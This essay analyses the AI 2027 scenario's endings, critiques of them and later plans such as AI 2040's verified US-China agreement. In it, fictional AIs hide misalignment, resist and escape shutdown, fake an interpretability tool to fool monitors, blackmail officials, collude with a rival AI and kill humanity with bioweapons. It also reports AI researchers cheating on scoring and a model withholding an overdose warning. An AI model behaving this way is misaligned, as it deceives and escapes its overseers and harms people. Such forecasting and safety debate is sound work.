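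Claude found fixes for all ten. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Claude closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would rise to 94 with Claude's method and to 68 with the humans'. The best fixes also improved scores on tests Claude had not been working towards, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

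This is good evidence for one part of the slowdown ending. OpenBrain gets from Safer-1 to Safer-2 by trying one training method after another and measuring each result, and an AI can already do that well when it has a score to aim for. The extra tests also make it less likely that Claude had only found ways to pass particular tests.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that anyone could realign a model like Agent-4. The ten failures all show up in tests, whereas Agent-4 recognises some tests and behaves well in them, so a method that raises its test scores may not change its goals. The models also differed in size by less than a factor of five, so the experiment provides little evidence about the jump from the best human researchers to superintelligence. Nobody in the experiment had reason to think Claude was sabotaging the work, whereas Safer-1, which does the equivalent job for OpenBrain,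 is known to be misaligned.

A related Anthropic project is closer to the step from Safer-2 to Safer-3. In it, AI models did research on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one. They succeeded with some approaches that the human team had expected to fail, but they also cheated on the scoring in ways the team had not foreseen. The team concluded that automated research is already practical where a score can settle who is right, and that the main difficulty is now designing good tests. OpenBrain faces the same difficulty with Safer-3, because no simple score can show whether a model smarter than its examiners has good intentions.

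Reading the AIs' work is hard too. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects at Arcadia Impact that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read through the records often misunderstood what had happened. When told to raise a score, the AIs sometimes cheated openly, and it was hard to predict when they would. These projects were few and small, while OpenBrain's researchers would have to follow many more, at far greater speed and with a rival close behind.

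A model with readable reasoning may also not be good enough for the job. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a forum post from late 2025, uses figures from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AIs can complete. Length means the time a skilled person would need, and a model's score is usually the longest task it completes half the time. GPT-5 scored a little over two hours. The post estimates that an AI able to replace the best coders would need to score about 800 hours, and that training one with readable reasoning would take more text than exists. If so, OpenBrain would have to invent a new design for Safer-1, and nobody knows whether a suitable one exists.

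That estimate assumed that progress would slow down, but it did not. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included a Claude model that could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. That is far short of 800 hours, but it makes the ceiling in the post look too low. The post's more general point still holds. If unreadable models turn out to be much better researchers, a company that insists on readable ones will need a larger lead than OpenBrain has.

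### Whether Agent-4 would let OpenBrain shut it down

Agent-4 never seriously resists the shutdown. MIRI's essay argues that this is hard to believe. A model like Agent-4 would have read about this scenario and would know that a committee might vote to stop it. It could prepare by copying itself outside the company, or by setting up a dead man's switch that would automatically do some damage if OpenBrain turned it off. If a scandal led to a shutdown, escaped copies could campaign for legal rights, and some countries might host them in return for help.

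Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors reply in a note that escaping would probably do Agent-4 more harm than good, since someone would eventually notice. A company might only restrict a model it caught lying, but it would react much more harshly if it caught the model escaping. They admit that they could be wrong. Agent-4 might struggle to make its successor loyal, which would give it less reason to wait, and outside the datacentres it could act without anyone's approval.

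Their reply is reasonable about escape, but it doesn't explain why Agent-4 fails to prepare inside the company. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's computer security, and AI 2027 says in a note to the race ending that it could probably break into some of the servers it runs on and change what the human staff see there. A model with that much access could plant a dead man's switch or tamper with the frozen copies that later give it away. The AI Futures Project later wrote a scenario in which Agent-4 resists.

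The slowdown is easier to believe if OpenBrain catches a model weaker than Agent-4, or if someone other than Agent-4 is in charge of security. This is a practical argument for stopping early, because by October OpenBrain can shut Agent-4 down safely only if Agent-4 has not prepared for a shutdown.

### Whether the President could merge the companies

The Defense Production Act is best known for letting the government require suppliers to fill its orders first. Using it to shut down the main projects of five of the country's richest companies would go much further, and the companies could fight the shutdown in court for longer than the scenario lasts.

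AI 2027 expects, in its notes, that the plan would be a legal and political nightmare if the companies' chief executives resisted, so in the story the President buys them off. They don't sue, and they accept token payments for their companies' computing power. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain, and the executives get a share in running it.

This deals with the executives but not with their shareholders, who would lose some of the most valuable assets in the world and get very little in return, and some of whom would surely sue. The executives also have little faith in OpenBrain's safety record, and they might prefer to let the government close OpenBrain and give its chips to one of their own companies.

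It would help if the President and the executives were badly frightened, but MIRI's essay predicts that political leaders would not be. They are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of Agent-4 and not see why OpenBrain had to build a different kind of mind. Its author is less sure about executives with an engineering background, who might persuade the political leaders. Still, the merger has to happen within about a month. OpenBrain needs it because, without the extra compute, it has no clear way to regain the lead it gave up in October.

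### Whether China would behave as written

The slowdown ending requires China to make several convenient choices. In December, China fails to get the mutual slowdown it wants but doesn't go to war. In February, the US tries to build an advantage large enough to overwhelm China and increases its cyberattacks on DeepCent. China makes vague nuclear threats but still doesn't attack. The President's strategy relies on this restraint, and if he has misjudged China, the slowdown ends in a war between nuclear powers.

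MIRI's essay predicts that a country that goes back to weaker models would be overtaken, and that both sides would cheat on any agreement. If both did pause, it argues, people who wanted to continue would take the models to other countries. It concludes that only a worldwide ban seems likely to work, and that one would be extremely hard to achieve. The scenario partly matches the prediction about being overtaken, since DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain but doesn't get ahead. OpenBrain's extra compute then decides the race.

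The slowdown ending also requires DeepCent-2 to be misaligned in a way that makes a deal possible. Its goal is to get resources for its own research, and what happens on Earth matters little to that goal, so Safer-4 can satisfy it by giving up little. If its goals included control of Earth as well, Safer-4 would have to give up much more. If it were loyal to the Chinese government, it would have no reason to betray that government, and the two countries would still be in an arms race with superintelligence on both sides.

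### The committee that controls superintelligence

Even if the technical plan succeeds, a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history. After the merger, the Oversight Committee has ten to twenty members, half of them technology executives and half government officials, including the President. An aligned AI follows orders, so whoever gives Safer-4 its orders could take over the country, and a few members consider doing so.

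They could give the AIs secret loyalties, so that the models seemed to serve everyone while obeying one person or faction. The committee tries to prevent this. All its members must approve any change to the Spec, which now prohibits the AIs from helping with unauthorised changes to their successors' goals. Members can also read each other's conversations with the models, which makes it difficult to use the models for plotting.

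Readable reasoning gives some further protection, because a hidden loyalty would show up in a model's thoughts just as a hidden goal would. But from Safer-3 on, people depend on AIs to tell them whether the next model is loyal to the whole committee or to one of its members.

The committee's first serious test is the November 2028 presidential election. Its members include the President and several of his allies, but few supporters of the opposition. It still lets both parties use its AI on mostly equal terms, partly out of principle and partly because it fears whistleblowers. The Vice President wins easily. MIRI's essay calls this much too hopeful and predicts that a president in that position would use the AIs to stay in power.

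AI 2027 leaves open what the committee does afterwards. Members who believe in democracy could go to the press or Congress, and if the committee is divided, the AIs can't all take one side. Control might then pass to Congress and eventually back to the public. But ambitious members could instead remove their opponents and keep control indefinitely, perhaps while still holding elections. Some might do this out of fear that a superintelligent investigator working for someone else could uncover their past crimes. AI 2027 treats both outcomes as plausible and expects the struggle to be mostly over by the end of 2028, though people outside the committee might not know who had won.

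## The race ending and the objections to it

In the race ending, the AIs take control from all the people who compete to control superintelligence in the slowdown ending. The race ending begins in October 2027, when the committee votes to keep using Agent-4. AI 2027 puts humans' last plausible chance to stop the takeover in December. People then live very well for about two and a half years, until Agent-4's successors kill nearly all of them.

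### The patch

OpenBrain says it is adding safety measures. In practice, it edits the Spec and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique. The warning signs disappear, and OpenBrain takes this as proof that the problem is gone. Agent-4's goals have not changed, but it is now more careful.

To build Agent-5, Agent-4 has to solve the same problem OpenBrain had in giving a new model the goals its makers want. Agent-4 starts out knowing little more than people do about how AI goals work, but it has 300,000 copies working at 60 times human speed. OpenBrain has about ten human alignment researchers and an older model whose judgement the researchers can't trust. Research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 also looks much like research on making it follow the Spec, so Agent-4 can do most of it without hiding it.

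Agent-4 isn't sure what it wants. Training has left it with many conflicting drives, such as learning, growing and producing impressive results, and it would have to decide which of them are its real goals. Instead, it gives Agent-5 a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. That means gathering power and removing threats so that Agent-4 can settle the details later.

When weaker models notice some of Agent-4's lies, it gives the same excuse as in the slowdown ending, that people couldn't understand the research. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, which the company ignores.

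### Agent-5 in the company and the government

In November Agent-4 works out how its own mind functions and rewrites much of it as very long, obscure code, creating Agent-5. OpenBrain debates whether Agent-5 is safe and then starts using it internally, with 400,000 copies sharing one memory.

Older models are supposed to monitor Agent-5. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and the company can't easily justify paying more for a worse model. Agent-4 also takes part, but it sides with Agent-5. Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system and has built a fake interpretability tool, which gives correct results in every test but reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless when used on Agent-5.

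Agent-5 also understands office politics better than anyone at OpenBrain. It shows the Oversight Committee impressive plans for new products, cyberattacks on China and better power plants, and the committee gives it more freedom to act. Meanwhile China's leader, frightened by his researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favour negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why he would stop while he is winning, and he continues the race.

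In the race ending, leading members of Congress, cabinet officials and generals have access to Agent-5 by December, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. It gives excellent advice and quietly trades favours. It may blackmail people, but only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. It could perhaps seize power openly, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off.

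### The arms build-up and the deal

By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field. OpenBrain releases it to the public after a safety case shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case is correct, but it doesn't cover Agent-5's own goals. The economy grows at an extraordinary rate, and politicians advised by Agent-5 pay generous support to people who lose their jobs. People ridicule safety researchers because the disasters they predicted haven't happened.

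DeepCent-2, the Chinese model, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two have different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Agent-5 tells the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs tell Beijing the same about America. Both countries deploy their AIs in their militaries and set up special economic zones, where an AI plans production and ordinary regulations don't apply. At first Agent-5 directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year the zones make a million robots a month.

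In 2029 the AIs propose to end the arms race they encouraged by having America and China replace them with Consensus-1, an AI that is supposed to want both countries to flourish. Unlike in the slowdown ending, neither of the AIs that design it is aligned, so Consensus-1, which has no rival, inherits the misaligned goals of both.

Consensus-1 waits before attacking. People enjoy cures for most diseases, a luxurious basic income and astonishing entertainment, and they trust the AI more with each trouble-free week. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean, and Consensus-1 gets permission to build where people live. About three months later it decides that people are in the way. It secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains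 and store copies, and datacentres and laboratories later cover the Earth.

The authors are much less sure that the AI would kill everyone than that humans would lose control of it. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing everyone below 50%, though many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Keeping people alive would take very little of the AI's resources, and it might care about them slightly. The authors also don't feel strongly about the date of the killing. They delayed it because an AI already in control loses little by waiting and would want to be sure it could survive without human workers.

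### The three claims behind the ending

The race ending depends on three claims, and a reader can accept some of them and reject others:

1. The leaders would continue despite the warning.
2. The model really is misaligned, and it passes its aims on to its successors.
3. A misaligned superintelligence could defeat everyone else.

The first claim is a prediction about what people would choose. The other two determine whether that choice is a mistake, so a committee member deciding how to vote needs to know how likely it is that both are true. Suppose the member gives the second claim a 50% chance, and the third an 80% chance if the second is true (both figures are invented). Racing then carries a 40% risk of losing control to the AIs, however likely the other members are to vote for it.

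### Whether the leaders would continue

MIRI's essay describes only the race ending as realistic. Its author expects the warnings to stay ambiguous because the models will sometimes behave very badly and at other times be extremely cooperative, so he thinks leaders will treat them like difficult employees. He also expects that by August 2027 people will have caught models lying and trying to escape, but that only alignment researchers will care.

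Gatlen's post *AI-2027 Response* gives more weight to warnings and public anger. Gatlen argues that if a company caught one of its models trying to copy itself to outside computers, the incident could split its staff, because no chief executive wants to be responsible for such a serious security breach. Gatlen also finds the scenario's politicians and executives strangely untroubled by bad publicity.

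The race ending requires the leaders to vote to continue in October, and then to use Agent-5, refuse China's offer, give the AI more freedom and let it into the military. Any of these decisions could go the other way, but the later ones largely follow from the first, because from November on Agent-5 controls much of the evidence the leaders see. The later decisions therefore lower the ending's probability less than they would if they were independent.

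The President's refusal of China's offer is the hardest of these decisions to explain. The offer comes from outside the company, the public supports talks, and a treaty would let America slow down without simply handing over its lead. In the story, he refuses because he thinks he is winning, which is believable, but a real president might at least have started negotiations to see what he could get.

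### Whether Agent-4 would pass on its goals

Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors had no satisfying method for predicting how well alignment would go. Most of them expected misalignment when they started, and he said he was confused about the odds. They listed possible goals for Agent-4 and chose the possibility that seemed most likely, which was that the AI starts to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as knowledge and power, for their own sake.

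Lifland recalls giving those goals a 10 or 20% chance, which is not an estimate of how likely misalignment is in general. An AI with different unwanted goals could also have reasons to avoid being shut down. In its essay, for instance, MIRI considers a messy mixture of desires left over from training more likely than a simple wish to succeed, and still expects the AIs to take over.

Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, asked why Agent-4 should succeed at once in aligning a more capable successor, Agent-5, when people find alignment so hard. Lifland's main answer was that Agent-4 puts in far more effort. He guessed that it does at least a thousand times as much good thinking about the problem as the human researchers could, and he recalled that it also holds back other research to give itself more time. He also suggested that an AI might find it easier to pass on goals it already has than people would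 to instil new ones. Filan pointed out that Agent-4 gives Agent-5 a different goal from its own, and Lifland agreed that this last suggestion probably didn't explain the story.

Gatlen takes the objection further. Agent-4 has about a month to make sure that Agent-5 will serve it, and if it fails, it will have built its own replacement. It might therefore do deliberately mediocre work on Agent-5, or point out dangers in the new design so that OpenBrain pays for more alignment research. Gatlen attaches probabilities to several steps of this argument and of a related one about the deal between the AIs:

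| Event | Gatlen's guess |
|---|---|
| Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 well enough within a month | 7.4% |
| Agent-4 believes it has done so | 21.3% |
| If it doesn't believe so, it delays Agent-5 by three months or more | 58.2% |
| DeepCent's model has enough influence for a deal to beat competing, if negotiating costs nothing | 69.9% |
| Copying Agent-5's values into another model with over 99% accuracy takes it more than a year | 90.1% |

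These figures are one author's intuitions, and the decimal places don't make them more reliable. If they are right, there is a 78.7% chance that Agent-4 doubts its own work, and so about a 46% chance (0.787 × 0.582) of a delay of at least three months.

A delay would help people only if they used it. OpenBrain would have longer to catch Agent-4, but DeepCent would also have longer to catch up, and OpenBrain might respond by pushing Agent-4 to work faster. If Agent-4 went ahead and failed, Agent-5 would have goals that neither Agent-4 nor OpenBrain intended. That would be bad for Agent-4, but it wouldn't make Agent-5 safe for people.

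Gatlen also doubts the deal between the two AIs. The weaker model can't easily check whether the stronger one is cheating in the design of Consensus-1, and combining two sets of values may be extremely difficult. A lottery might suit them better. In Gatlen's example, a fight gives Agent-5 a 40% chance of winning and DeepCent's model 10%, with a 50% chance that both are destroyed. A lottery with odds of 80 to 20, in which the loser is deleted, would double each model's chance of surviving, but someone would still have to make the loser accept the result.

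According to MIRI's essay, superintelligences would probably manage a fair split. If they couldn't, people might be able to play one off against the other, but might also be caught in a war between two AIs that control most of the world's new weapons.

### Whether anyone could resist

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, challenges the third claim. He argues that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in the race ending while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario's charts include cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world that can do that should also be much better at protecting people from a virus.

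He suggests that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that immediately tell infected people to stay at home could cut it by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

One person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others if none of them is immune. Cutting that by a factor of 18 leaves at most one, so the outbreak would shrink or at least stop growing. But all three measures would have to work almost everywhere. If the tests missed a new virus, the other two measures would cut transmission by a factor of only six, and a disease as infectious as measles would still spread. Consensus-1 could design its weapons to evade the tests, although Buterin also wants sensors that look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in the environment.

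Buterin does not expect people to win easily, but he thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI from attacking if it is already powerful and has much to lose. This fits the story's Consensus-1, which waits until it is almost certain of success, though better defences might only make it wait longer.

His argument has three conditions. Local authorities that Consensus-1 doesn't control must run physical security, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack every defence at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to resist. He thinks the first condition might or might not hold. He is optimistic about the second, because developers with good AI tools could find the flaws in their software before releasing it. To meet the third, he wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices, are loyal to them, and warn them about manipulation. Politicians,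 civil servants and key company staff would need these most urgently.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that nobody in the race ending can build a loyal AI of that quality. OpenBrain never learns how, DeepCent has raced just as hard, and he imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their rivals during 2028. He argues that the AIs could fund impressive defence projects while quietly neglecting the ones that would stop them. Secure computers wouldn't be enough either, because a country such as France would still have to defeat an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He concedes that a real takeover might look more like a messy war than the clean strike in the story, which the authors kept simple partly to save words.

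Tom Davidson doubted that the AIs could neglect defence research so easily. He said OpenBrain could ask its AI and a group of human experts for their 50 best ideas each, and treat a good idea missing from the AI's list as a warning sign. Kokotajlo answered that some employees would be suspicious but would never persuade enough of their colleagues. Davidson also proposed offering a misaligned AI a reward for exposing the others. Lukas Finnveden liked the idea, but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer the AIs enough, even if doing so would prevent a takeover.

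Kokotajlo's reply depends heavily on the second claim. It works if every powerful AI is misaligned, because then nobody trustworthy can build the defences. If one strong AI were loyal to people, the argument would depend on how far it could lag behind the others and still build the defences in time. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too long, but Davidson thinks it might be acceptable, since factories and weapons take years to build, however clever the AI is.

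### Whether people would adopt AI fast enough

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools. They expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. This prediction also challenges the third claim, because people give Agent-5 most of its power by letting it do things.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence at length before replying to it. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse, and found that most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Although 40% of American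 adults had used generative AI by August 2024, its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that the fastest adopters matter more than the slowest. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, even though hospitals may be cautious about buying a sepsis tool. In a survey of government employees, 51% used AI at least several times a week. The takeover in AI 2027 mainly requires adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, and an AI company doesn't need permission to use its own model for research.

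This is a good answer for the companies but a weaker one for governments and armies. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore its advice, while generals in the race ending let Agent-5 into the military even though they are uncomfortable removing people from decisions. The survey figures show that people use AI a lot, but not that they let it decide.

The AI Futures Project concedes that factories and robots face more barriers, and by the scenario's own numbers its factories seem to expand too fast. AI 2027 says the robot economy would double in about a year by itself, and faster if it can trade with the human economy. If it doubled every six months, production would rise from one million robots a month at the end of 2028 to eight million a month, or 96 million a year, by mid-2030. That is roughly the number of motor vehicles the world makes now, and too few to fill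 large parts of the ocean, as the scenario describes. The takeover may not need that many robots, but the scenario's timetable needs growth to speed up well beyond that rate.

The two sides have since written an article together, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), but they still disagree about the pace of change. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to speed up sharply once AIs automate AI research, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual improvement from year to year.

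### Which objections would make racing reasonable

If Buterin's objection is right, extinction is less likely, but he still wants AI development to slow down. He considers superintelligence in ten years less risky than in three, and in thirty years less risky still, because people would have longer to build defences. He also thinks his argument implies that racing China is more dangerous, because if one AI is far stronger than all the others and turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be able to resist it. Kokotajlo agrees that building one dominant AI and hoping it is aligned shouldn't be treated as the only way forward.

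In the earlier example, suppose better defences halved the AI's chance of defeating everyone, from 80% to 40%. The risk of losing control would fall from 40% to 20%, which is still a very large risk to take for a lead of a few months. Lifland's doubts about extinction matter even less to the vote, because people the AIs kept alive would still have lost control of their future. If Gatlen is right, the committee would have more time to catch Agent-4, but still no reason to leave it in charge.

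The case for slowing down would largely disappear if Agent-4 were aligned or if the patch had fixed it, because OpenBrain would then give up its lead for nothing. None of these critics argues that this is likely, but Lifland is uncertain enough about alignment to leave it possible, and the committee has only circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 is misaligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to removing the reason for a pause in research. They think AI's benefits and risks come much more from its use in the world than from its development. If they are right, OpenBrain could keep improving its models while being careful about where it lets them act. But it would still have to stop Agent-4 from running the company's computer security and designing its own successor, two jobs OpenBrain has already given it without waiting for anyone outside to adopt it.

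## Scenarios with smaller leads, more rivals or another choice

OpenBrain can consider slowing down in October 2027 because its lead gives it time to do so. AI 2027 puts the other companies three to nine months behind at the start of the story, and by the time of the vote the argument is only about DeepCent. Other scenarios give the leading project less time, put more companies near the front, or have a president decide instead of a committee. The two most detailed also come from the AI Futures Project, so they change the situation in AI 2027 but keep its basic assumptions about fast takeoff and misaligned AI.

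### Two American rivals one month behind

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* keeps AI 2027's dates and changes two main assumptions. OpenBrain now has two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each a month behind, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. DeepCent begins more than six months behind, then steals Agent-2.

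With rivals this close, the companies can't keep their best models to themselves. They sell new agents to raise money for chips and power. Unemployment jumps, and the public turns against AI. Then a hospital network has NeuroMorph's model update the software that dispenses its drugs. The model removes a rarely used safety check to make the software faster, and four intensive-care patients die. NeuroMorph's records show that the model had identified the possibility of an overdose and didn't warn the engineers.

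The deaths set off protests, and Congress approves $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute spent on safety from 4% to 9%, while Elaris spends 7% and OpenBrain 3%. Elaris also keeps its model's reasoning readable for longer than the others because its customers value reliability. When Elaris stops doing this, it uses NeuroMorph's interpretability research to train Elara-3, which turns out to be aligned.

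In October the memo about Agent-4 leaks, as it does in AI 2027. NeuroMorph merges into Elaris. The President orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other, and Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has hidden the worst evidence and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides it can't keep running a model that is "more likely than not to be misaligned", and the President has Agent-4 shut down.

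Agent-4 prepared for this weeks earlier by letting Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's model, which is also misaligned, agreed to work with the copy. By November China is ahead of the US for the first time. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its help to governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept.

The President uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's compute to Elaris, which uses 20% of its compute for alignment and control. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris datacentre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI keeps advancing. The two hostile AIs, Agent-4 and DeepCent's model, put their own chance of taking over at only 10%, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. DeepCent's model will get half of space, Agent-4 will get a quarter, and Elara-3 will look after the last quarter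 for the US and its allies.

The White House agrees. Countries switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute for a few months, until the first chips are ready for Consensus-1, the treaty enforcer from AI 2027. By the end of 2028, a speed limit on AI development has replaced the ban. People survive and prosper, but they have given up three quarters of the universe.

### What each change does to the outcome

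The extra rivals make it easier for the President to shut Agent-4 down. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has to fall back on its own older models. In this scenario, the US can switch off Agent-4 and still have Elara-3, which another company trained differently and which can also act as an outside examiner. According to the scenario's author, the job losses and hospital deaths that follow the earlier releases also prepare the public and the government to react strongly to the memo.

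The shorter lead has less effect than one might expect. The author thinks closer competition would push companies to neglect safety, but gave this little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% of its compute on alignment in AI 2027. Still, a one-month lead would leave time for very little realignment, and OpenBrain slows down only because the President forces it to.

Having more companies also makes it more likely that at least one succeeds at alignment and that at least one fails. Suppose each of three companies had a 30% chance of aligning its model, independently of the others. There would be a 66% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.7³) and a 97% chance that at least one fails (1 − 0.3³). In practice they would share methods and mistakes, so both figures would be lower.

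What happens next depends on which kind of AI is stronger in a conflict. According to the scenario, an aligned AI has the advantage that it can tell the truth about itself and, if people believe it, use their chips and have their support. A misaligned AI can break laws without asking anyone and concentrate on fields where attack is easier than defence.

This scenario is not good evidence that three companies are safer than one, because its author also made alignment slightly easier and the government more competent. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. If Elara-3 had been misaligned too, the President would have handed OpenBrain's compute to another hostile AI.

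Agent-4's resistance causes most of the damage after October, including the near-war and the loss of most of space. Kokotajlo, in a comment on the scenario, admits that Agent-4's quiet shutdown was a flaw in AI 2027. The resistance also destroys America's lead over China. DeepCent closes a gap of more than six months through two thefts, without an American pause. A company that plans to use its lead for safety work therefore has to prevent such thefts first.

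The ending is still close to AI 2027's slowdown ending, which surprised the author. He tried one version without Consensus-1 and another with a fairer treaty, but ran into problems with both and doesn't know whether he just lacked imagination. He also let the deal hold partly because that was easier to model, and finds it just as plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to a world war. Kokotajlo thinks the upheaval and the treaty happen a bit too quickly and easily, though he takes them seriously.

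### Five plans for an American president

In the group's other scenario, *AI 2040*, the choice comes in 2029 and belongs to a US president who has just won an election dominated by AI. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo describes five options:

- **Plan D:** The companies race to superintelligence as fast as they can.
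- **Plan C:** The US burns its lead. It regulates AI, but only enough to cost a few months, so that it still beats China.
- **Plan B:** The US burns its lead and also sabotages Chinese AI to make the lead last longer.
- **Plan A:** The US and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify.
- **Plan S:** Governments shut it all down.

The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes Plan C as roughly AI 2027 with a bit more awareness. The slowdown ending fits that description at first, then moves closer to Plan B when the US steps up its cyberattacks on DeepCent. AI 2040 includes a short scenario for each alternative. In Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the US refuses to let China check its compliance.

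In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) had already sorted a similar set of plans by how much time each provides for safety work. Plan A is an international agreement that gives about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, which it uses to work on misalignment. Plan D provides even less time. Greenblatt concluded that people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where a company's leaders and staff matter most.

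Nine months later, Greenblatt co-wrote AI 2040 with five others, according to the forum post *AI 2040 Plan A thread*. This is compatible with his earlier position, since he says in a comment that Zvi quotes that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile.

A lead long enough for his Plan B might be possible. Anthropic has published two scenarios for competition with China in 2028, and argues that the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. They would have to stop Chinese companies from evading chip controls and from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic is among the companies that would benefit from such a lead. Someone would still have to decide to use the lead for safety work.

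### Why the AI 2040 authors prefer an agreement

Kokotajlo's main argument against the leading project slowing down alone is that its lead would give it too little time. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would probably have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and might have to restart some training with a different design. Four halts of three months each would take a year, and a three-month lead would cover only the first.

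He gives two further reasons. A model can hide its misalignment, as Agent-4 does, so developers can't fix each failure as they would an ordinary bug. A safe model may also take longer to build, just as a car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without them.

Kokotajlo expects the whole job to take more than a year and doubts that people working alone could finish it in ten. He hopes that a huge workforce of trustworthy AIs, about as good as human experts but thinking 100 times as fast, might solve the problem in a few years. People would first have to make AIs they can trust. Someone who already had such AIs could argue that a short pause was enough, because three months of work at that speed would contain 25 years of thinking. Kokotajlo's estimate of years, even with these AIs, is far more pessimistic than the slowdown ending he helped write, where OpenBrain gets from a suspect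 model to a trusted one in three months.

A longer lead would also leave other problems unsolved. A company that used its lead wisely would still end up as the only one with superintelligence, and China would still have reason to attack before that happened. In AI 2040's Plan A, the US therefore deliberately lets other companies and countries catch up, trading its lead for time.

### How the agreement would work

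Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the plan, explains the agreement in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments first take joint control of new AI chips, which is relatively easy because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. They then find existing chips through sales records and the enormous power use of large datacentres. According to the plan, they could trace an estimated 98.5% of these chips. Finally, they move the chips to licensed datacentres, where each side's auditors can see what the other side is doing.

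Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to prepare. 80,000 Hours puts the initial cost in single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new datacentre. Companies would also publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios that they should reveal "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model.

AI would continue to improve, up to a limit that both countries raised together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AIs were about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs, under heavy guard, for alignment research. If the research went well, superintelligence would follow in 2040; otherwise, the pause could continue.

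A long pause creates its own danger because the world keeps building chips. Kokotajlo estimates that if the deal collapsed, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Tom Davidson calls this the problem of dry tinder. The plan would therefore put each side's new datacentres within the other's reach, so that each would destroy the other's if the deal collapsed. The US might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, or each side might hold a kill switch for the other's machines. A critic quoted by Zvi doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese datacentres, especially if they were put there to be easy targets.

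### Whether either side would cheat

The most serious technical objection is that a country could sign the agreement and keep racing in secret. *Introducing Plan A* assumes that each side will try, and that China might hide the 1.5% of its chips that inspectors can't trace. If research speed depended only on the number of chips, those chips would need about 67 years to do what all of China's chips could do in one. The paper estimates that a secret project could set off its own takeoff much sooner, in a little over a decade. A shorter estimate makes sense because the secret project could read everything the open ones published.

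That estimate leaves little margin for a plan that runs from 2029 to 2040. It also conflicts with the promise that the pause can last as long as alignment requires, because each extra year gives a hidden project more time.

The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of winning in this scenario, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. One reader objected that China could gain even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would still have slowed America down. That's true, but China would get that benefit by signing, whether or not it cheated, so the objection is a better explanation of why China would sign than a reason to expect its secret project to win.

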